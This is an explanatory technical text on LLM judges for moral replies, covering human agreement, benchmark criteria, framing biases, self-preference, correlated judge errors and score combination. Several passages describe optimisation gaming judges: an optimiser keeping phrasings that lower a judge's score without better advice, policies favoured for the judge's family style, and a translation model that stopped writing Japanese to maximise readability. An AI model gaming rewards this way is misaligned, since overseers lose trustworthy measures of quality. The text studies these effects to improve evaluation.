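Models agree closely with people about how good or bad a single act is. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model label 229 short descriptions of acts on five levels, from −2 for extreme harm to +2 for exceptional virtue. Their prompt gave an example for each level, such as poisoning a neighbour's dog for −2, drinking orange juice in the gym for 0, and returning a lost wallet with the cash inside for +1.

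Three people labelled the same acts independently, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.948. The model's label matched the median human label for 207 acts and was one level off for another 21, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.969.

These figures are higher than those for empathy or coherence, but they are for ratings of severity, which differs from ethical tension. Poisoning a dog is very wrong but involves no dilemma, and the woman faces a dilemma even though none of her options is extreme. The acts also cover the whole range from cruelty to heroism, which makes agreement easier. A severity score could still help measure how badly a reply's advice breaks a norm.

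### Checking a reply against expert criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closest to measuring how well a text acknowledges a conflict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own criteria, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria. About 39% of them concern identifying the relevant considerations, and the rest concern weighing them, reasoning clearly, giving useful advice and avoiding harm. A judge decides whether the text meets each criterion, and the score combines the results using weights between −3 and +3. A reply that names both sides of a conflict therefore gains points, but it would lose points under the three-term objective, which subtracts ethical tension.

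To test the judges, two experts independently checked answers from three models to 100 of the dilemmas. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. The best judge, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, reached a macro-F1 of 77% against one expert's verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert agreed with and the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave.

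If two raters say "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. On that assumption, the experts' kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 88%, and the judge's macro-F1 of 77% to a kappa of about 0.55. The judge's figure is the lowest of five, one for each model and one for each of two kinds of dilemma, so its typical agreement was somewhat better, but still seems lower than a second expert's. An open model, GPT-oss-120b, came within about one point of GPT-5 at roughly an eightieth of the cost.

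The criteria also seem fairly neutral between conclusions. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions to 30 dilemmas, and their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that a judge can score how a text handles a conflict without favouring one way of resolving it. Length is more of a problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score that corrects for length, and an optimiser would need a similar correction.

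### How the wording of the criteria changes the score

Models scored only about 60 to 75 out of 100 on *MoReBench*. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this is partly because of how the experts worded their criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, each criterion should cover one point and describe something most good answers would include, but many combine several conditions, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane.

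Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 of the experts' criteria with model-written ones that made the same or a closely related point. The same answers met the experts' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 then checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed new wording for those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The revisions changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

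The rise alone is not evidence that models reason well, because removing conditions from a criterion makes it easier to meet, and language models both chose and rewrote the criteria. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody can say what a given score means in human terms without human answers for comparison.

The rewriting changed the level of the scores more than their order. The rank correlation between the models' old and new scores, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.85, and the top three and bottom three models stayed in place. A threshold of 80 would have failed every model before the rewriting and passed every model after it. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 11.7 to 7.6 points.

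Models can list considerations that they leave out of their answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a list of criteria for a dilemma, the list covered 89% of what the experts had asked for, but its ordinary answers covered only 71%. A judge could therefore list both sides of a conflict before it sees the reply, then check the reply against that list. The coverage scoring may have been lenient, though, because even the lists from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%.

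### Looking for conflict inside the model

Another possible measure ignores what a model writes and looks at its internal activations. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read those activations. One learned from examples about duties and rules (deontology) and another from examples about consequences (utilitarianism). Xu and colleagues defined the conflict between them as

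C = |pD − pU| · min(cD, cU)

where pD and pU are the probabilities that the two probes predict and c = 2·|p − 0.5| is how confident each probe is. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. An unsure probe pulls the score towards zero.

Xu and colleagues then had models answer high-conflict and low-conflict prompts ten times each and measured how much the choices varied. The correlation between conflict and variation was 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Conflict therefore accounts for 8% to 13% of the differences in stability, which is probably an overestimate because the test left out prompts with middling conflict scores. The difficulty of a prompt might also produce both the conflict and the variation, and they did not control for it.

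Later checks cast more doubt on the probes. Their predictions often changed when the researchers reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. When the researchers shifted the model's activations in a direction that a probe had found, this changed whether the model chose option A or option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes may be detecting the style of the test questions, so C is not ready to be used as a measure of tension.

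### Small changes that alter the meaning

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested how much this agreement depends on familiar wording. They reworded 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. Then 374 people and four models rated the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person rated either the original or the reworded versions.

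| What the person did | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
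| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. Between the two wordings, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42.

The high correlation on the original items doesn't show whether a judge handles the middle of the scale, where most dilemmas belong. People rated every item either clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (−1.96 or lower), so a judge that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages.

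The models are old, and newer judges may do much better. Some of the reworded scenarios are also odd, including one about a man who stops his wife from meeting aliens. The method is still worth copying, because a developer can make such pairs with little effort. For example, if the woman's father had got lost walking home instead of driving, he would not have endangered other drivers, and a judge's tension score should fall sharply.

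### Retelling the same dilemma

A judge should also give similar scores when a text is reworded without changing the moral facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Gemini 2.5 Flash then altered the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered versions and found that all kept the core conflict.

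| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short cue meant to shift blame, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

For comparison, the models gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs of an identical prompt for 8.3% of posts. Trivial edits therefore had no clear effect beyond this chance variation, but changing the point of view did. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since a neutral third-person account no longer shows how the narrator sees the quarrel. The study can't settle this because it has no human verdicts on the altered posts. The 55% figure is also uncertain, because a second model had to turn free-form advice into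 a verdict, and two people doing the same task agreed with a kappa of only 0.57.

The verdicts were least stable for posts with something to be said on both sides, which a tension score should rate highest. Altering the post changed 54.0% of the verdicts that no one was at fault and 50.6% of those that everyone was, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other party.

The instability of a model's verdicts is an unreliable measure of ethical tension because it also depends on which model is judging. In repeated runs on the same sample of these posts, the entropy of DeepSeek V3's verdicts was nearly four times that of GPT-4.1's.

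The result also means a program may get different scores for the same dilemma if it shows one judge the raw conversation and another a third-person summary.

### Yes, no and a rating scale

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of or opposed actions in 20 dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it, but even on these simple questions the two answers were often inconsistent.

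This can happen because a model favours the word "yes" or "no", the option listed first or last, or endorsing something. Huang separated the first two causes by swapping the order of the options. With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, on a scale where −1 would mean always answering "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. When "no" came first, the position effect changed sign and the bias was −0.49.

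Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to detect a preference for endorsing, which swapping the order does not reveal. GPT-5.6-Luna had seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, but the new test showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever action the question proposed. A developer who tested only for word order would have picked this model as one of the best.

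The biases were largest when a model leaned only slightly towards one course of action and nearly disappeared when it leaned strongly, so measurement was worst for the closest dilemmas, as it was with the Reddit posts.

Rating scales did much better. Huang had the models rate each course of action separately, using 24 formats that combined different scales, wordings and directions, and took the difference between the two ratings as the model's stance. Stances run from −1 to +1, and a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between formats. Free-text answers gave similar results. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a separate judge classified them, the classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the rating-scale results.

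Separate ratings also suggest a way to score the tension in a situation: it is high when both courses of action get similarly poor ratings. Similar ratings show that the choice is close, but so is a choice between tea and coffee. The ratings must also be poor because each option in a dilemma has a serious moral drawback. Nobody seems to have tested such a score against human ratings.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

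Pairwise choices might not put replies in a consistent order, as scores always do. A judge could consider A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and no set of scores could represent those choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for such cycles. The models chose the worse of two acts, each of which violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles in six sets of acts, from the most to the least severe, and saw each pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, set of acts and order.

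In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair in only 8 sets (13%). A model that chose by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles in 0.24% of sets (7! / 2²¹), so the choices were far from random, though Wasson and colleagues see the structure as weak. Some acts within a set were more severe than others, which makes them easier to rank.

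The effect of order is harder to justify. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid the inconsistency in the models' choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to share a hierarchy, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. So if a study reports only a judge's average moral preferences, readers can learn little from it about how the judge would choose between two particular replies. The models ran without reasoning, and it is not yet known whether reasoning would make their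 choices more consistent.

### Human judgments shift with framing too

People are inconsistent moral judges too, but some evidence suggests that models are often more so. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which the order and wording of moral questions changed people's answers, and they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. But Huang cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models contradicted themselves on approve-or-oppose questions far more than people did. When Subasic and colleagues reworded judge prompts for other tasks, ten people were also much more consistent than the models.

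The comparison needs to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant context to dilemmas in which breaking a rule would help someone. They spelled out the good consequences, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. In a survey of 132 people, these changes raised support for breaking the rule by 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. Most shifts for the 22 models were between 5 and 15 points.

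A shift of this kind can be reasonable, since many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers. But nobody thinks an act is worse because it is described second. The human evidence is therefore a reason to accept some sensitivity to context, but it gives little reason to accept the effects of order and answer format.

Even when people's and models' judgements shift by similar amounts, different contextual factors cause the shifts. People reacted most to relationships, while most models reacted most to consequences, and a model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same direction when the context changed. An LLM judge's framing effects are also easier to exploit than people's, because an optimiser can try thousands of phrasings on the same judge and keep whichever gets the lowest T, even if the advice is no better.

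### Disagreement that is not error

Averaging over several raters, like averaging over several runs, reduces random error, but moral ratings can also differ because people hold different views. Suppose ten people rate how far the blunt reply conflicts with what the woman owes her father. Five think people can break a promise to a parent immediately when lives are at risk, so they rate the conflict 1. The other five think she should at least talk to him first, so they rate it 5. Both groups have understood the reply, but the average of 3 matches nobody's opinion, and adding another hundred raters would not resolve the disagreement.

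A developer can tell measurement error from a difference of opinion by asking the same people to rate the same replies again, either later or with the question reworded. If a person's ratings change for no good reason, the cause is measurement error, but if they stay the same and still differ from someone else's, the two people have different opinions. Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC can't separate these causes when each person rates each reply only once, so a low value may mean that the rubric is vague, or that it is clear and people disagree about the answer.

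Zhang and colleagues found a case in which models agreed on a moral question that divided people. They asked 25 people who was morally better, someone with one heroic act and one minor wrong or someone with two minor good deeds. Across five such comparisons, two participants chose the same person between 49% and 58% of the time, hardly more than chance. All ten models favoured the person with the heroic act in every comparison. Adding more judge models to the panel would have made the verdict look more certain, even though people were still divided.

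Opinions also differ between societies. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various behaviours are in different countries and compared the answers with national survey averages. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. The models are now old, but the gap is another reason to decide whose opinion a score should predict.

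It helps to give the judge model questions that have a right answer, such as whether a reply mentions the danger to other drivers. The experts' kappa of 0.75 on such criteria suggests that people can mostly find that answer. But people can disagree about how much a daughter's promise should count against the danger without any of them being mistaken. The rubric therefore has to specify that weighting, or the judge model will apply one without anyone noticing.

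## Self-preference and errors that judges share

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text from its own model or model family higher than other judges or people do. Judges from different families can also make the same mistake, which is harder to notice because the judges agree.

### Measuring the own-family premium

To measure self-preference, every judge has to score text from every generator (a model that wrote some of the text). Suppose that three model families, A, B and C, each supply one judge and one generator, and that the judges give these average empathy scores:

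| | Text by A | Text by B | Text by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Judge B | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Judge C | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Judge B scores its own family's text highest, but so does judge A, so B's text may simply be good. It is fairer to compare different judges on the same text. Judge A gives its own family's text 3.7 and the other two judges average 2.95, a gap of +0.75. But judge A is lenient with everyone, so its usual gap has to come off:

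own-family premium = gap on own family's text − average gap on other families' text

The gaps on other families' text should exclude the judge from the family that wrote the text, because that judge's score may also contain a premium. For text by B, this leaves the gap between judges A and C, which is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0. For text by C, the gap between judges A and B is 3.9 − 3.4 = 0.5. The average is 0.75, so judge A has no premium.

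| Judge | Gap on own family's text | Average gap on other families' text | Own-family premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.15 | −0.75 | +0.60 |

Only judge C has a premium, even though it scores its own family's text slightly below the average of the other two judges. The adjustment can matter as much in real data. In Keeman and Keeman's study, it cut Gemini's premium of 0.99 points by more than half.

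Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a similar table with twelve models. The models answered questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and judged one another's answers against yes/no criteria. They compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models and subtracted that judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 points too many, and Gemma-4B, a small Google model, gave its own 10.9 too many. Five of the twelve judges scored their own answers slightly too low. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which suggests that empathy scores may be especially prone to it.

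### Recognition, familiarity or better text

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text, because the wording is familiar, or because the text is better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued for recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those of other models and people. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models that became better at it also preferred those summaries more strongly.

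Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the preferred ones may have been better. Recognition and quality are hard to separate in any case. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found that stronger models are better at recognising their own text, partly because models claim authorship of whatever text they consider better.<br>

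*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also found that recognition accuracy depended on how the researchers presented the task, so a single accuracy figure for a model means little.

Familiarity may explain self-preference. A language model assigns a high probability to wording like its own, and a judge may reward text for being predictable. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less closely related to predictability than to self-recognition or output length.

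In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including coherence. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

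Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

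Authorship labels had a much larger effect. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of who had actually made them. The difference for coherence was 0.29. This matters for revision loops, where a prompt may tell the judge that the draft is its own, although it could omit this without any drawback.

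However, hiding the author's name may not prevent self-preference when the judge reads real text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, whereas the label experiment would suggest an increase.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tested another possibility, that judges vote for their own bad answers because they can't tell which answers are bad. They took cases in which a judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model. If the judge votes for its own bad answer 40% of the time and for the other model's bad answer 35% of the time, only the extra five percentage points can be self-preference.

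Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. The share was about 1% on a set of mathematics problems but larger on open-ended tasks, at 21% for general instructions and 32% for questions that test truthfulness. These percentages may not apply to empathy, because the judges were older models and other language models decided which open-ended answers were better. Still, much of what earlier studies called self-preference was probably difficulty in judging hard cases. The cause of the rest is unsettled.

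### What human labels add

The table of judges A, B and C cannot show whether judge C is wrong, because that depends on how people rate the same text. If people rate the text by A, B and C at 3.2, 4.0 and 3.4, judge C overrates its own family's text by 0.6, relative to its usual strictness. If they instead rate the text by C at 4.0, judge C is merely strict, and judges A and B both underrate that text by 0.6.

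Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put human ratings into a regression. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is:

judge's score = a + b · (human score) + g · (own text) + f · (family's text) + error

"Own text" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family's text" is 1 if a related model wrote it. a captures the judge's general leniency, and b captures real differences in quality. g and f then measure the extra score that the judge gives to its own text and to text by related models when people rate the texts equally.

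Three trained people rated each of 5,364 replies from nine models. Compared with these human ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies too high, and judges from both families also favoured other models from their own family. Llama 3 8B scored its own replies too low. The effects were small, but some were as large as the difference between the two leading models.

The method depends on good human ratings, because when they are noisy, some real differences in quality are counted in g. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters averaged only 0.28. A judge's preference that people don't share, such as one for long replies, can also distort g if the judge's own replies are unusually long or short.

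Further measurements can help separate the other explanations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability the judge assigns to each reply and checks how much the family effect changes when the regression includes it. If the effect shrinks, familiarity may explain part of it. A developer can test for recognition by having an unrelated model paraphrase the replies, provided people confirm that the quality is unchanged.

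### Why the bias matters more in optimisation

In a comparison between models, self-preference adds a few points to one model's average. In best-of-n selection or training, all the candidates usually come from one policy, so an equal bonus for every reply would cancel out. But some replies will sound more like the judge's model family than others. If the judge scores those replies higher, optimisation will favour them whether or not they are better.

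Random errors point in different directions and partly cancel over thousands of training steps. A preference for the family's style pushes the same way at every step. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how a consistent bias among human raters enters training, and the same mathematics applies to a judge. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is

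new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

An extra reward of b therefore multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(b/λ), so a small bias has a larger effect when λ is smaller and the system optimises harder. If two replies are equally good but one gets an extra 0.2 for its style, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 when λ is 0.1 and by a factor of 55 when λ is 0.05.

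*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores can consistently push a policy towards or away from a hidden trait, such as a preference between two animals. In one setting, when the judge was the policy's own model, the score differences due to the trait pushed the policy towards it in all 16 runs. When a judge from another model family scored the same replies, the differences pushed the policy away from the trait in 13 of the 16 runs. The correlations were only about 0.1 in size.

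A developer can guard against this by checking the result with a judge from another model family. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* describes a caregiving chatbot built on a small Qwen model, whose reward comes from a much larger Qwen model.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) rescored some of the trained model's replies with DeepSeek-V3.2 and used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation. Checking with other model families can reveal a bias specific to the Qwen family, but not one that all three families share.

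### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they agree with people. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The answers concerned health, finance and everyday life. One rubric, task quality, asked whether an answer met constraints that a rater could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind:

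| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the subjective rubrics, the language-model judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges must therefore have shared something that the people did not. The data can't show whether this was a blind spot, a habit of style or something else.

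The "geometry" in the title refers to treating each rater's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. Once each rater's average is subtracted from their scores, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two raters. Judges that agree with each other but not with people form a bundle of arrows that points in a different direction from the human raters' arrows, and averaging the judges gives an arrow in the middle of that bundle.

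Self-preference does not seem to explain the gap. On a separate set of health questions, judges rated answers from their own model family no differently than other judges did, after adjusting for answer quality. The pairs of judges that agreed most closely came from different companies.

### When experts split and models do not

Judges can also share an opinion on a question that has no agreed answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, five on each of three questions. They all used the same official marking rules and reference answers.

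The examiners agreed well on two of the questions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), as did a panel of three leading models. On the third question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules don't specify how many marks to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the range that the two more generous examiners used, and three scored between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, though not consistently. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. The models had taken one side of a genuine disagreement between the examiners, so their higher alpha does not show that they were better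 markers.

The evidence is weak, because the models were classified from three answers and the "majority" is two people against one. But the same thing happened with the moral comparisons in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where all ten models agreed and people were divided. Choosing the judge that best matches the average human rating may not help, because when people split as the examiners did, this method favours judges that side with the majority.

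### How much a panel can help

Developers often average several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. How far this works depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Suppose each of k judges has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

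error variance of the average = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

More judges shrink only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges leave 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, or 60% of one judge's error variance:

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
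| 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

By the same arithmetic, a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated this number for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

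Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher within a family than between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. These were classification tasks, so the correlation for empathy scores might be higher or lower.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. The nine-judge vote was slightly more accurate than the best single judge on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%), but less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%). The variance formula assumes equally good judges. If one judge has an error variance of 0.2 and another has 0.6, with a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of about 0.29, which is worse than the better judge alone. But finding out which judge is better requires human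 labels.

Averaging was more useful in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. On task quality, the average of two judges matched the human ratings slightly better than another person did. On linguistic acceptability, the angles in the paper correspond to correlations with the human ratings of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.43 for another person and 0.40 for an unlimited panel, a figure extrapolated from five judges. A panel may therefore close much, but not quite all, of the gap between one judge and another person on a subjective rubric.

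Averaging a panel's scores dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but not an error that every judge makes. If judge C adds 0.6 to text from its own model family, the average of five judges rises by 0.12. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In training, a developer can reduce it further by leaving the policy's own family off the panel.

Before paying for a panel, a developer can estimate ρ from a few hundred replies with human ratings. The developer corrects each judge's scores for leniency, then subtracts the average human rating of each reply to get that judge's errors. ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. Several people should rate each reply, because noise in the human average enters every judge's errors and makes ρ look too high.

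## Combining the scores and choosing between replies

To choose between replies, a program has to combine their scores for empathy, coherence and ethical tension. The three-term objective does this with a weighted sum. The weights alone don't show how much each score affects the choice, because even a heavily weighted score has no effect if every candidate gets the same value.

### Weight times spread

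Suppose a policy writes many replies to one message. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 for empathy, 0.05 for coherence and 1.2 for ethical tension, and all three weights are 1. If the scores vary independently, the variance of J is 0.3² + 0.05² + 1.2² = 1.53, nearly all of it from tension:

| Term | Weight × spread | Share of the variance of J | How often J orders two replies as this term alone would |
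|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.3 | 5.9% | 58% |
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.2% | 51% |
| Ethical tension | 1.2 | 94.0% | 92% |

The last column assumes normal distributions, and choosing at random would give 50%. Although the weights are equal, the program usually picks the reply with the lowest tension score.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this for GRPO, the training method that rewards each reply for beating its group's average. The correlation between one term and the reward that drives training is

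(variance of the term + its covariances with the other terms) / (spread of the term × spread of the total)

When the terms are independent and equally weighted, a term's correlation with the total score is its standard deviation divided by the total's. In the example, this is 0.97 for tension (ignoring the minus sign) and 0.24 for empathy.

They also trained small models to translate English into Japanese, adding an accuracy score to a readability score that varied more. Neither score came from an LLM judge. For one Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its simple English sentences scored 0.99 for readability.

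### Rescaling the terms

Ichihara and colleagues address this by dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them. With this change, the Llama model reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. *GDPO* (2026) also rescales each reward separately. Scaling every score from 0 to 1, as the 2021 therapy coach did, is not enough, because one score may vary across the whole range and another across only a small part of it.

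Rescaling amplifies noise when a small spread is mostly due to chance. In the example, it would multiply coherence by 20, and if the spread of 0.05 is only variation between runs, the program would be choosing partly at random. The problem is worse in small groups. If seven of eight replies get 5 for coherence and one gets 4, the 4 is 2.6 standard deviations below the average, which is as extreme as a score can be in a group of eight. It is safer to estimate the spread around each message's average from a large set of replies, and to subtract the variance due to chance before rescaling. If little variance remains, the term shouldn't be scaled up.

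Rescaling scores so that each criterion's influence matches its weight can make rankings less accurate, even when the correct labels are used to do the rescaling. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judge models score replies against yes/no criteria. They defined a criterion's gain as the average score of replies that meet it minus the average score of replies that don't, so its actual influence is its weight times its gain. They then used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies noise in the scores.

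Fan and colleagues had more success when they capped how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two candidates. In the three-term objective, capping differences in tension would keep that score from determining nearly every choice, without amplifying the noise in coherence.

### Sums, thresholds, harmonic means and products

Even when the terms are well scaled, a sum lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. Suppose the woman whose father got lost also receives a *middling reply*, which says that her worry is understandable and that she might mention his driving at his next check-up. People give it 3 for empathy, 4 for coherence and 3 for ethical tension, meaning conflict with the norm of not leaving strangers in danger. The table shows the scores for this reply and the candid reply, which mentions both the promise and the danger. The scores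 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with tension reversed so that 1 is best.

| Reply | Empathy | Coherence | Low tension | Average | Harmonic mean | Product | At least 0.5 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.19 | No |
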